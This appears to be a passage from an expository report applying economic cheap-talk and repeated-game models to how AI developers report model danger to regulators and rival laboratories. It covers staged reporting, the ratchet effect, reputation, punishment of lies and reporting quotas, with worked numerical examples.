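With longer lists, disclosure has to be gradual. A journalist can expect at least 0 by disclosing nothing and waiting, so he won't make a disclosure that is too likely to give his rival the answer. If he discloses K of his n remaining names, his expected payoff is at most β(K/n) + α(1 − K/n). With these numbers, that is negative when K/n exceeds 3/4, so neither journalist ever discloses more than three-quarters of his remaining names at once. If both start with 1,000 names, one of them may need five disclosures to get down to a single name, even at the fastest possible rate.

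Blume and Park construct equilibria in which the rivals disclose gradually, taking turns to reveal a few names, usually two, until one of them finds the answer. When disclosures can follow each other quickly, the rivals lose almost nothing from the delay.

These longer exchanges need evidence. If the journalists could invent suspects, and each had three names left, one could open with a factory that was not on his list. He would not risk giving away the culprit, and his rival would respond by disclosing two real names. Longer sequences of truthful cheap talk collapse for the same reason. The exchange also fails if the journalists can only rule out factories that are not on their lists, because neither can then learn anything about the remaining names from the other's silence.

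### Which parties resemble the rivals?

Two laboratories may closely resemble the journalists. Suppose both have seen the same dangerous behaviour in their models, and each has a shortlist of training methods that might cause it. The first to find the cause could sell a safer model. By analogy, we expect the laboratories to exchange test results a few at a time, and only if each can check the other's. They would also need some confidence that their combined results contained the answer. In a variant of the journalists' example where the two lists are equally likely to share one name or to be identical, no equilibrium reveals the culprit if false accusations are ruinous enough.

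A developer and its regulator usually fit the game less well, because a developer does not lose a prize when an agency identifies a danger first, and both may be relieved. The exception is a disclosure that one side can use against the other. Suppose a developer suspects that one of three security lapses let outsiders copy its model, and the agency has narrowed the cause to two of them. If the developer finds the cause first, it can report it and ask for leniency, but if the agency finds it first, the agency can impose a fine. The developer is then in a position like that of the journalist with three suspects, and it has reason to disclose one lapse at a time.

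Even then, the screening motive works only if the side that learns the answer acts at once and visibly. A journalist has to publish to win, but an agency can spend months building a case in secret, so a developer could not treat the agency's silence as a sign that the disclosed lapse was harmless. Both the analogy and this weakness are inferences from the model.

More information about rivals may also make a race between laboratories more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models competitors that trade safety against speed, and finds that revealing their capabilities to one another has two opposing effects. Fudenberg (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, finds that faster monitoring also has mixed effects. When firms trust each other moderately, there is an equilibrium in which they stop before disaster. Faster monitoring can at first eliminate this equilibrium,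 because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is fast enough.

### Warnings that look like tactics

A regulator worries that a developer will understate the danger, but a competing laboratory may worry that the developer will overstate it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) studies two laboratories that each have a private early-warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model's "hysteresis trap", laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

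If a laboratory discloses only its most alarming evidence to make a warning look more severe, it can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. According to the model, warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself.

A genuine log may not persuade a rival, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Each test gives an alarm 50% of the time if such models are dangerous and 5% of the time if they are safe, independently of the other tests. If the rival knows the laboratory ran only one test, an alarm raises its estimate of the probability of danger to 71%.

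Suppose the laboratory ran 20 tests, and the rival has time to check only one log, chosen by the laboratory. A safe model gives at least one alarm in 20 tests about 64% of the time, and a dangerous one almost always does. So a log showing an alarm, though genuine, raises the probability that the model is dangerous only to 28%. If the rival could see that the other 19 tests had given no alarm, it would conclude that the model was almost certainly safe, because a dangerous one would have set off about ten alarms.

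## Successive reports about the same model

In staged reporting, the regulator decides several times about one model whose danger θ stays the same, so the parties can reuse the single-report equilibrium. At b = 0.1, the developer says at the end of training whether the danger is above 0.7, and the regulator sets the restriction at 0.85 if it is and 0.35 if it isn't, then keeps it there. Repeating the decision multiplies the developer's loss from either message by the same factor, so its choice doesn't change, and the later reports add no information. Whether they could add any depends partly on how much the developer cares about later decisions when it writes the first report.

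### An impatient developer can reveal everything

Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several decisions that depend on the same unchanging state. They found that the sender can reveal the state exactly within a finite number of periods, which is impossible with a single report if the sender's bias is above 0.

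Their simplest example has two decisions and a sender that, at the first report, cares only about the first decision. An AI team in a hurry to start using a model internally might be in this position. With the scale reversed to measure danger, b = 0.05 and θ = 0.6, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Before internal use, the developer reports that the danger is 0.025, 0.475, 0.6 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the regulator sets a restriction of 0.5.
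2. Before release, the developer says that the danger is 0.6, and the regulator sets 0.6.

Every other level of danger belongs to a similar group. For example, 0.3 goes with 0.7. Each group averages 0.5, so every first message leads to the same restriction, and a developer that cares only about internal use has no reason to lie.

In the second report, the developer can only choose among the levels in its group, because the regulator would respond to any other claim by assuming the worst level in that group. The developer wants a restriction of 0.55, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.475. Telling the truth is best whenever the levels in a group are more than 2b apart. The closest two levels in any group differ by 1/8, so the method works for b below 1/16. Groups of two would not be enough, because 0.52 would have to be paired with 0.48, which is only 0.04 away.

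Full revelation can leave the regulator worse off. In this example, the regulator loses 0.083 on internal use, the same as if it had heard nothing, and 0 on release. If it used the best single report for both decisions, it would lose 0.016 on each, or 0.032 in total. The regulator would prefer to wait for the exact truth only if the release decision mattered more than about four times as much as internal use.

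### The ratchet problem

A developer that also cares about release would misuse this procedure. If its model has danger 0.6, it can first name the group 0.075, 0.425, 0.55 and 0.95. The restriction on internal use is still 0.5. Before release, the developer can then claim 0.55 and get exactly what it wants.

Economists call a related problem the *ratchet effect*. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after learning from its performance. The firm underproduces so that the planner won't set a more demanding scheme later. A developer may similarly understate danger in an early report because the agency would remember an admission of danger at every later decision.

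Suppose that b = 0.2 and θ = 0.6, and that the agency tries to reward early candour. It promises to set the restriction on internal use 0.2 below the reported danger, which is what an honest developer wants. At release it will set the restriction equal to the reported danger. If both decisions matter equally, the developer's losses are:

| Reported danger | Restriction on internal use | Restriction at release | Developer's total loss |
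|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 |

If internal use were the only decision, the developer would report 0.6. Because a decision about release follows, it does best to report 0.5. With n later decisions of equal weight, it would understate the danger by bn/(n + 1), which is 0.16 when n = 4.

The regulator could restore honesty by being even more lenient at first. If it set the restriction on internal use 0.4 below the reported danger, the developer would lose 0.08 by truthfully reporting 0.6 and 0.10 by reporting either 0.5 or 0.7. In general, the first restriction must be b(1 + n) below the reported danger, so honesty requires more leniency as the number of later decisions, n, grows. With one later decision and b = 0.2, the regulator would lose 0.16 this way, more than the 0.12 it would lose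 by using the best single report twice. With b = 0.1, leniency would be better for the regulator, which would lose 0.04 instead of 0.062.

However, the agency would be tempted to break its promise. Once it hears that the danger is 0.6, it wants to impose a restriction of 0.6 immediately. A developer that expects this will not report 0.6, so the leniency works only if a rule binds the agency to it.

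Patience can make the problem worse. In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm can commit only to short-term contracts with a worker who knows his own productivity. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same contract whatever his productivity and never learns how productive he is. The comparison with AI is only suggestive, because the firm pays its worker but an agency does not pay a developer.

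### How a patient developer could reveal everything

Golosov and colleagues found a way to keep the regulator from acting on its temptation. Each of the developer's early messages recommends a restriction but is consistent with very different levels of danger, so the regulator can't tell which level is the true one. The developer later reveals the exact level if the regulator follows the recommendations, but gives no further information if the regulator ever departs from them.

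Suppose the regulator knows the danger is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and has four decisions to make. If it ignores the advice, it will choose 0.5 each time, and its expected loss is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. If it accepts a recommended restriction of 0.2 for the first two decisions and then learns the truth, its expected loss is 2 × (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.50. So it is willing to follow advice that it knows is wrong for the first two decisions.

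The recommendations must also give the developer no reason to misreport. They vary between groups so that a developer that joins the wrong group to get a milder restriction later loses at least as much on the early decisions as it gains from that restriction.

Golosov and colleagues prove that this works for equally patient parties if b is at most 1/61, the horizon is long enough and the regulator's initial beliefs are suitable. Full revelation then takes at most about five periods. But at b = 1/61, a single report with six possible messages already lowers the regulator's loss from 0.083 to about 0.005. Full revelation therefore improves little on a single report in the cases the theorem covers.

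The early restrictions can also be extremely weak. In the plotted example, with b near 1/61 and four periods, they lie roughly between −0.1 and 0.2 on the reversed scale, however dangerous the model is. The most dangerous possible model goes almost unrestricted for two periods before its developer reveals how dangerous it is.

If every level of danger were equally likely, the regulator would lose 0.67 by setting a restriction of 0 on all models for two periods, and half as much by ignoring the reports for all four periods. A regulator would follow the advice only if it expected a large share of models to be almost harmless.

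The results are better when the developer is impatient and the regulator is very patient. Full revelation is then possible for almost any initial beliefs and any b below 1/16, and the regulator's average loss approaches zero over a long horizon. Golosov and colleagues suggest that this result may be a reason to hire consultants instead of permanent advisers. A developer racing to release a model may be impatient enough, but an agency whose directors leave after a few months may lack the necessary patience.

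The threat to stop talking is hard to sustain because both sides would gain by continuing to talk. The lottery that ends a long conversation is hard to sustain for the same reason. In the illustration above, a developer with a small bias whose model has a danger of 0.9 would rather admit this than face a restriction of 0.5.

### Could a legal form ask for this?

A legal reporting form would more naturally use severity levels, such as low, medium or high. Each level covers an interval of danger, which a later form might divide into narrower intervals. Golosov and colleagues prove that reports of this kind can never reveal everything, no matter how many periods there are.

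In the last report that divides an interval, each possible answer fixes one restriction for all the remaining decisions, so the developer compares the same two restrictions every time. The factor 1 + δ + δ² + … appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the condition for a single report, which allows only a limited number of intervals. For the same reason, if a single report conveys nothing, as when b is at least 1/4, successive reports with ordered levels convey nothing either.

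Successive reports that use ordered levels can still do slightly better over two decisions than a single report used for both. In an example with b = 1/12, the developer first says whether the danger is above 0.75. If it is, the regulator sets 0.88 for both decisions. If not, the regulator sets 0.38 for the first decision, and the developer then says whether the danger is above 0.54. For the second decision, the regulator sets 0.65 if it is and 0.27 if it is not.

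The regulator's total loss is 0.052, compared with 0.055 when it uses the best single report twice. A developer that hides a danger just above 0.75 initially gets a restriction of 0.38, which is weaker than even the developer wants. This deters hiding, as the lottery does in a long conversation before one decision. However, more final intervals are not always better. Golosov and colleagues describe an equilibrium at b = 0.08 with four final intervals that is slightly worse for both sides than one with three.

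At larger biases, the parties can adapt Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, in which developers of very safe and very dangerous models first send the same message. In another example from the same paper, b = 0.256 and the wait for a second decision replaces the lottery. The regulator first chooses 0.75 if the developer reports an extreme value (below 0.018 or above 0.942) and 0.48 otherwise. If the value is extreme, the regulator learns which extreme it is before the second decision. The regulator's total loss is 0.144, compared with 0.167 if it ignored all reports.

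A form might approximate this by asking whether test results fell far outside the developer's predicted range, but not in which direction, though this is an inference from the model. The agency would have to impose a restriction of 0.75 on some nearly harmless AI models until the next decision.

The groups needed for full revelation would be much harder to put into law. A penalty for false statements wouldn't rule out the statement "the danger is 0.025, 0.475, 0.6 or 0.9", because it could be true. But a duty to answer follow-up questions would rule it out, as would an agency's duty to act immediately on evidence of severe danger. A statute that obliged developers to keep reporting would also take away their threat to fall silent. Golosov and colleagues do not suggest that their equilibria resemble any communication scheme in use.

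### When the developer's aims are uncertain

A lasting fact may also be about the developer. Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether the developer shares its aims, but can find out after each decision whether the report was accurate. The developer's aims may stay the same while the reported facts change from one decision to the next.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how a sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when the sender gains by exploiting that reputation. Even a hostile sender may tell the truth while little is at stake.

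Suppose a hostile developer would gain 1 from a successful lie at internal use, 1 at limited release and 5 at general sale. Suppose also that the regulator would detect the lie before the next decision and ignore all later reports. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, lying at once is worth 1, while waiting until general sale is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 if the regulator still believes the developer then. The developer therefore has reason to report truthfully twice and lie the third time.

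If every hostile developer waited like this, a regulator would learn nothing about a developer's aims from a clean record. A regulator that initially thought there was a 20% chance of hostility would still think so just before general sale. If half of the hostile developers instead lied at the internal-use stage, a truthful report at that stage would lower the chance to 11%. This suggests that a regulator learns more from early reports when the developer already has something substantial to gain by lying.

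A well-meaning developer may lie too. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an adviser who either shares the decision maker's aims or always wants a higher action. The adviser has imperfect evidence about which of two equally likely states is true, and the decision maker learns the state after acting. The same adviser then advises on a new problem.

In an AI version, a biased developer always wants leniency, so "safe" takes the place of the message that favours a higher action. Suppose the developer's tests are right three times in four, and the regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer shares its aims. If both decisions matter equally to a biased developer, it always says "safe". If a well-meaning developer reports honestly, the regulator's trust changes as follows:

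| Report | What the model turns out to be | Chance that the developer shares the regulator's aims |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | Safe or dangerous | 100% |
| "Safe" | Safe | 43% |
| "Safe" | Dangerous | 20% |

An accurate report of safety lowers the regulator's trust, and a false alarm raises it. A well-meaning developer with good test results therefore has some reason to call its model dangerous, so that the regulator will listen to it next time. With these numbers and Morris's formulas, the developer would do this only if the next decision mattered at least about 12 times as much as the current one. A developer might also want a good reputation for other reasons, such as winning government contracts, which would make it more willing to raise a false alarm.

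Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough to the well-meaning adviser, the first report conveys no information. As well-meaning advisers say "dangerous" more often, the word carries less information and the regulator responds to it less. A false alarm then does less harm to the current decision, which tempts advisers even more to raise one.

Concern for reputation also has benefits. A biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to protect its reputation, and the decision maker learns whom to trust. Morris finds that the overall effect can be good or bad.

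The result depends on the developer's evidence being imperfect and impossible to prove. If the developer could show afterwards what its tests had found, concern for its reputation could keep it honest, so an agency has reason to require developers to preserve their test logs. The result also depends on the kind of bias. As Morris explains, the hostile adviser in Sobel's model wants the opposite of whatever decision is right. It therefore has no fixed favourite message, and a well-meaning adviser can tell the truth without looking hostile.

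### When the regulator chooses when to stop

Sometimes the regulator's main decision is when to end the process. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (Aradhye, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) studies a receiver who hears "continue" or "quit" from a sender in each period and can stop only once. The state changes independently every period. Both sides prefer to stop at a higher state, but they may disagree about how long to wait for one. If both are patient enough and the game has a fixed last period, the only informative equilibrium is one in which the receiver obeys and the sender gets its best possible outcome.

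For example, suppose a developer builds a new version of a safeguard in each of two months, and the agency must approve one of them. The quality q of each version is uniform between 0 and 1. The agency's payoff is q and the developer's is q², so the developer is more willing to wait for an excellent version. With δ = 0.8, the developer recommends waiting if the first version's quality is below 0.516. If the agency could see the quality itself, it would wait only if the first version's quality was below 0.4.

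The agency still obeys. After "wait", it expects a payoff of 0.258 from approving the first version and 0.4 from the second. Its overall expected payoff is 0.573, compared with 0.5 if it approved the first version blindly and 0.58 if it could see the quality itself, so it loses only 0.007 by leaving the choice to the developer.

If δ is below 1/3, communication fails. At δ = 0.2, for example, the developer would recommend waiting whenever the first version is worth less than 0.258. In those cases, the first version would be worth 0.129 on average and the second only 0.1, so the agency would approve the first version anyway.

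The example depends on the second version being independent of the first. If the danger did not change, "wait" would also be bad news about every later month, and the ratchet problem could return. Aradhye and colleagues leave gradually changing states to future work.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) models a lasting state and an irreversible choice of when to stop, but its sender commits to a sequence of experiments whose results the receiver sees. With full commitment, the sender needs to send only "continue" or "stop now" together with an action to take. By analogy, the model fits a testing programme whose rules bind the developer in advance better than it fits reports that the developer can word freely.

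## Regular reports on new models

A developer that reports on a new model every few months has a reason to be honest, because a regulator that catches it lying can distrust its later reports. To see how strong this incentive is, suppose each period brings a new model whose danger θ is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the running example, and independent of the danger of earlier models. The regulator learns the true danger after setting the restriction. Unlike in the models of Sobel and Morris, the regulator already knows the developer's bias, so it learns nothing new about the developer's aims from a lie.

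### The threat of permanent distrust

Suppose the regulator believes every report until it catches a lie. From then on it ignores the developer and sets a restriction of 0.5 for every model. While the regulator believes it, an honest developer loses b² on each model, because each restriction is b stricter than it would like. If it understates the danger by b, it gets exactly the restriction it wants, so a lie gains it b². (It gains less if θ is below b, because it cannot report a danger below 0.)

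Once the regulator stops listening, the developer's average loss rises from b² to b² + 1/12. Lost trust therefore costs it 1/12 in every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12 today. Honesty is the better choice if

b² ≤ δ/(12(1 − δ)), which simplifies to δ ≥ 12b²/(1 + 12b²).

With b = 0.2, a lie gains the developer 0.04 and the condition is δ ≥ 0.32. A developer that weights the next period a third as much as the current one would report the exact danger every time, and the regulator's loss would be 0. The best single report at this bias leaves the regulator with a loss of 0.061.

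The condition is harder to meet if some lies go undiscovered. If a lie is discovered with probability q, the expected loss from lying is multiplied by q, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 12b²/(q + 12b²).

| b | Smallest δ if every lie comes to light | Smallest δ if one lie in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The last column is probably closer to the case of AI, though this is an inference. A model that could help with an attack may never do so, because nobody tries or because the safeguards hold. If an attack does happen, investigators may not trace it to the model.

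The truth may also come out late. Suppose every lie comes to light four reports after the developer tells it. A developer that has lied once will lose the regulator's trust anyway, so it might as well lie in the next three reports too. With b = 0.2, it then stays honest only if δ is at least about 0.75. More frequent reporting doesn't solve this if the truth still takes a year to emerge, because the developer compares a year of successful lies with the distrust that follows, however many reports it files in that year.

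Mistaken accusations also weaken the threat. Suppose the regulator catches one lie in ten but also mistakes 2% of honest reports for lies. Honesty becomes less valuable, because even an honest developer loses the regulator's trust after 50 reports on average. The smallest δ that keeps the developer honest at b = 0.2 rises from 0.83 to 0.87.

The threat of permanent distrust does not deter some developers from lying. Suppose a developer wants the lightest possible restriction, and its loss equals the restriction y. Its restrictions average 0.5 if it is honest, and every restriction is 0.5 if the regulator ignores it. Its average loss is the same either way, so it lies however patient it is. Wilson and Vespa (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*. If a sender always wants a higher action and does not like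 risk, the threat of babbling cannot make it reveal everything to a receiver who then uses the information purely for the receiver's own benefit.

The threat of ignoring a developer's future reports deters lying only if the regulator would be strict without them. In the earlier example with two possible decisions, three models in ten were dangerous and the uninformed regulator halted every model. An honest developer would get seven models in ten cleared. Lying about a dangerous model would gain it one clearance today but lose it an average of 0.7 clearances in each later period, so it would stay honest if δ were at least 0.59. But if only one model in ten were dangerous, the uninformed regulator would clear them all, because its average loss would be 0.4 from clearing every model and 0.9 from halting every model. The developer would then prefer to have its reports ignored, since all its models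 would be cleared.

### Why both sides would rather start afresh

Even when distrust would hurt the developer, the regulator may not carry out its threat to ignore reports after a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, by Kivinen and Kuzmics, compares this to a parent who tells a child "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me" but does not really want to ignore the child for ever. With b = 0.2, ignoring the reports raises the regulator's average loss from 0 to 0.083 and the developer's from 0.04 to 0.123. Both would therefore gain by agreeing to forget the lie, and a developer that expects this has no reason to be honest in the first place.

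Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria that are *weakly renegotiation-proof*, a standard from Farrell and Maskin (1989). An equilibrium specifies how the two sides continue after anything that might have happened so far. It fails the standard if one of these continuations is worse for both sides than another, because they would then agree to switch.

Their main theorem says that under this standard the regulator cannot even come close to its best possible payoff, however patient both sides are. The argument has three steps:

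1. While the regulator punishes a lie, it must do at least as well as in normal times. Otherwise both sides would want to end the punishment.
2. If the regulator makes almost perfect decisions in normal times, it must also do so during the punishment. It can do this only by following the developer's reports closely.
3. A regulator that follows the reports closely is easy to deceive. The developer could lie during the punishment and do better than it does in normal times, so the punishment would not deter it.

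The theorem requires some conflict of interest between the two sides. It also requires the receiver to have exactly one best action in each state, and a different one for every state, which rules out punishments that leave the receiver no worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the receiver has two equally good actions, one of which is very bad for the sender. The receiver can then get its best payoff without any risk of renegotiation. An agency might have such a choice between two equally safe review procedures, if one is much more burdensome for the company. This suggests, though only by inference, that an agency gains from penalties that don't require it to make worse safety decisions.

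### Leniency in return for the truth

In the surviving equilibria, the two sides can compromise. The developer reports the danger truthfully, and the regulator sets a restriction somewhat lighter than it would like. If the scale is reversed so that θ measures danger, the restriction is θ − λb, where b is the developer's bias and λ is the share of it that the regulator accepts. On each model, the regulator loses λ²b² and the developer loses (1 − λ)²b².

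Kivinen and Kuzmics show that when the parties are very patient, λ can lie anywhere between a minimum that depends on b and 1/2. Solving their equations for b = 0.2 gives a minimum of about 0.26. At this minimum, a model with danger 0.6 would get a restriction of about 0.55. After a lie, the regulator still believes the developer's reports, but for some time it sets no restriction below 0.20, even for harmless models.

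| What the two sides do (b = 0.2) | Regulator's loss | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, and the regulator sets y = θ | 0 | 0.040 |
| Truth, and the regulator compromises | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Truth, with a minimum restriction after a lie | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| The regulator ignores all reports | 0.083 | 0.123 |

The minimum restriction hurts the developer because its safest models no longer get light treatment. The regulator loses no more under this restriction than under the usual leniency, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. If the developer kept lying during the punishment, its loss would still be about 0.022, no lower than in normal times, and the punishment would start again.

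The regulator also has to keep its promise of leniency. If it imposed the full restriction of 0.6 after an honest report of 0.6, the developer would report less precisely for a while. For example, the developer could describe all models with danger above 0.5 in the same words, so the regulator would lose detail about the most dangerous models. The regulator would also have to set restrictions 0.2 lighter than it would choose based on these vaguer reports.

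The regulator's losses are smaller than the theorem might suggest. A loss of 0.003 is about a twentieth of the loss from the best single report. At b = 0.5, where no talk about a single decision helps, the regulator would lose about 0.008 under the compromise. This loss rises with b but never exceeds 0.017, about a fifth of the loss from ignoring all reports.

A compromise can work even with a developer that always wants the lightest possible restriction. In the uniform example, Kivinen and Kuzmics's formula for such senders has the regulator set each restriction 0.13 below the true danger. After a lie, the regulator sets no restriction below 0.37. A truthful developer faces an average restriction of 0.37 normally and 0.57 during the punishment, so it has a reason to avoid the punishment that it did not have when the regulator threatened to ignore its reports.

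The compromise is much harder to accept if the regulator can only clear or halt a model, because it must then sometimes clear a model whose developer has admitted that it is dangerous. In the paper's two-action example, the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example, that three models in ten are dangerous, and that the regulator loses 4 by clearing a dangerous model and 1 by halting a safe one. By the same reasoning, the regulator would have to clear about 15% of the models it knew to be dangerous. An agency could hardly defend that, so it needs intermediate restrictions if it wants to reward candour.

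These results depend on strong assumptions about what each side can see. In the basic model, each side learns the other's whole strategy after every period, so the regulator learns even what the developer would have reported if the danger had been different. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that the theorem and the compromise with graded restrictions still hold if both sides observe only the true state, the message and the action. Even then, both sides always learn the true state before the next report, so the results do not establish how lenient a regulator would have to be if it discovered only one lie in ten. Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume that the states are independent from one period to the next.

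### Policing reports that nobody can check

As Jain showed, a regulator that never learns the truth can still count the developer's messages. It can use these counts to enforce honesty by giving each message a *quota*. In the running example, three models in ten have danger above 0.7. Suppose the regulator sets a restriction of 0.85 for models the developer calls "high risk" and 0.35 for those it calls "low risk". It divides the reports into blocks of 100 and applies the stricter restriction exactly 30 times in each block. Once the developer has used "low risk" 70 times in a block, the regulator treats every remaining report in that block as "high risk", whatever the developer says.

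The developer can now choose which models get the stricter restriction, but not how many. Suppose b = 0.3 and the developer has two models, with danger 0.2 and 0.9, but only one "low risk" label left. Its total loss is 0.265 if it gives the label to the safer model and 0.965 if it gives it to the more dangerous one. It would like lighter restrictions on both models, but since one must get the stricter restriction of 0.85, it prefers that to be the more dangerous one.

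The same holds for any size of bias. When the number of strict and mild restrictions is fixed, the developer's loss is lowest if the more dangerous models get the stricter ones. With two labels, the regulator's loss is about 0.031 for any b. The best single report does as well only if b is 0.1 or less. With ten equally common labels, the regulator's loss would fall below 0.001. These figures leave out the mistakes the regulator makes near the end of a block because of the quotas.

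Jain's formal model has finitely many states. He proves that, over a long relationship, the two sides can reach any equilibrium outcome of a single exchange in which the sender must use each message with a fixed frequency. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the sender can do as well as if it could commit in advance to a reporting rule.

How much each side benefits depends on the quotas. In one of Jain's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts the second reform, 1 for the first and 0 for neither, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker gets 4 for adopting the good reform, 0 for the bad one and 3 for adopting neither. In a single conversation, the think tank can get at most 1. If it must recommend each reform half the time, it can be completely honest and get 1.5, while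 the lawmaker gets 4. If the quotas let it recommend the second reform two-thirds of the time, the think tank gets 1.67 and the lawmaker only 3.33. By analogy, an agency should set the quotas itself rather than adopt the shares a developer proposes.

### A regulator that must sometimes ignore what it knows

*Goodwill in Communication*, by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), reaches a more negative conclusion about a similar situation. As Jain explains, they found that repetition without feedback cannot improve a sender's payoff if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. Their sender also never sees the receiver's actions, but they use a different definition of equilibrium.

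The equilibrium must be a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does what is best for it after every possible history. Suppose the developer has been honest and the "low risk" quota is full, but the next model is also low risk. Under the quota, the regulator should restrict this model as if it were dangerous. But the regulator knows that it isn't, and ignoring the quota would have no later consequences because the developer never sees the regulator's decisions. The regulator therefore sets 0.35. A developer that foresees this can call every model "low risk", because the regulator will not enforce the quota.

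Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, which allows each side to forgo a very small gain. With long blocks, an honest developer exceeds a quota in only a small share of reports, so the regulator loses almost nothing by enforcing it. The two results therefore rest on different assumptions about whether a regulator would accept a few decisions it knows to be wrong to keep the system working. An agency bound by a rule might, but one that decides each case on its merits probably would not.

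Blocks would have to be very long to make these wrong decisions rare. If three models in ten are high risk on average, an honest developer's block of ten reports will contain exactly three high-risk models only about a quarter of the time. The quota forces the wrong restriction on an average of 11% of the models in a block of ten, and about 4% in a block of 100. A developer that finished four models a year would need 25 years to complete the longer block.

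### Quotas when capabilities keep rising

A fixed share of "high risk" reports makes sense only if the share of dangerous models is stable. Jain lets the state change over time and even resemble the previous state, but its long-run distribution must stay the same, and both sides must know that distribution. If each generation of AI models is more capable than the last, the distribution may shift steadily towards greater danger.

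Suppose that a few years later the danger of new models is uniform between 0.4 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. Half of them exceed 0.7, but the quota still lets the developer call only 30% "high risk". A developer that follows the quota as honestly as it can will use the "high risk" label for models above 0.82. One model in five will have danger between 0.7 and 0.82 and get the "low risk" label. Models labeled "low risk" will have an average danger of 0.61, but the regulator still sets 0.35 for them.

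The regulator's average loss is then about 0.059. If it ignored the reports but knew the new distribution, it would set 0.7 for every model and lose only 0.03. An outdated quota can therefore be worse than no reports.

The regulator could update the quota, but it would need to know how quickly the danger is rising. The developer probably knows this best, and it has reason to understate it. A quota can stop a developer from understating the danger of one model compared with another, but the regulator cannot use it to tell whether all of them have become more dangerous.

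A strict quota also limits how many warnings the regulator acts on. Once the developer has used "high risk" 30 times, the regulator would treat the next warning as "low risk", which no safety agency should do. The regulator could instead set a minimum number of "high risk" reports but no maximum. A developer that wants leniency would rarely use the label more often than it had to, so the minimum alone would achieve most of the quota's effect. At b = 0.2, the developer would still exceed the minimum for models with danger above 0.8, because it would prefer a restriction of 0.85 to one of 0.35.

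A quota could also apply to departures from a trend that outsiders can measure. The developer might have to say whether each model is more or less dangerous than its public benchmark scores suggest, and answer "more" about half the time. This works if the benchmarks keep predicting danger equally well, but fails if developers find ways to raise danger without raising the scores, or if the tests become too easy. Both proposals are inferences from the theory and are not formally modeled here.

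If successive models resemble each other, the regulator can check the order of a developer's reports as well as how often it makes each one. In another of Jain's examples, the state stays the same from one period to the next with probability 2/3. The sender reports honestly in odd periods and must repeat its message in the following even period. If it ever fails to repeat it, the receiver ignores it from then on. The receiver's average payoff is 2.33, compared with at most 2 when it polices only how often the sender uses each message. A regulator could similarly question a developer that called one model "high risk" and a close successor "low risk", although a new safeguard might explain the difference.

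### What people do in the laboratory

In the single-exchange experiments mentioned earlier, senders tended to exaggerate but still revealed more than they would in equilibrium. They revealed less when their interests diverged more from the receiver's, as the theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) tested whether the restricted messages in most of these studies had encouraged the exaggeration. Senders who could write in ordinary language still exaggerated and still revealed more than they would in equilibrium.

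One might expect repeated exchanges to make people even more honest, since they add a reason to tell the truth. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this and found that the results looked more like babbling. In each round of their experiment, a sender learns whether an investment is good or bad, with equal odds, and recommends investing or not. The receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all. The payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

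| Receiver's decision | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff if good | Receiver's payoff if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial investment | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No investment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sender always wants the receiver to invest more, like a developer that always wants lighter restrictions. In a single exchange, the sender's recommendation conveys nothing useful, and the receiver makes a partial investment. Participants were in sessions of 14 or 16 people, and each played 15 repeated games with δ = 3/4. In the main version, the same two people stayed together throughout each game.

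With these payoffs, honesty can last only if the receiver shares the gains. Later rounds together count three times as much as the current one. Suppose the receiver invests nothing after bad news. A sender who honestly reports a bad investment gets 0 now and an average of 1/2 in each later round, worth 1.5 in total. A sender who lies gets 1 now and 1/3 in each later round, once the receiver stops believing it. That is worth 2 in total, so the sender should lie.

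Now suppose the receiver still invests partly after bad news. An honest sender gets 1/3 now and an average of 2/3 in later rounds, worth 2.33 in total, so it should tell the truth. The receiver also gains, averaging 5/6 per round instead of 2/3. Wilson and Vespa call the partial investment after bad news an *information rent*. It serves the same purpose as the lighter restriction in Kivinen and Kuzmics's compromise.

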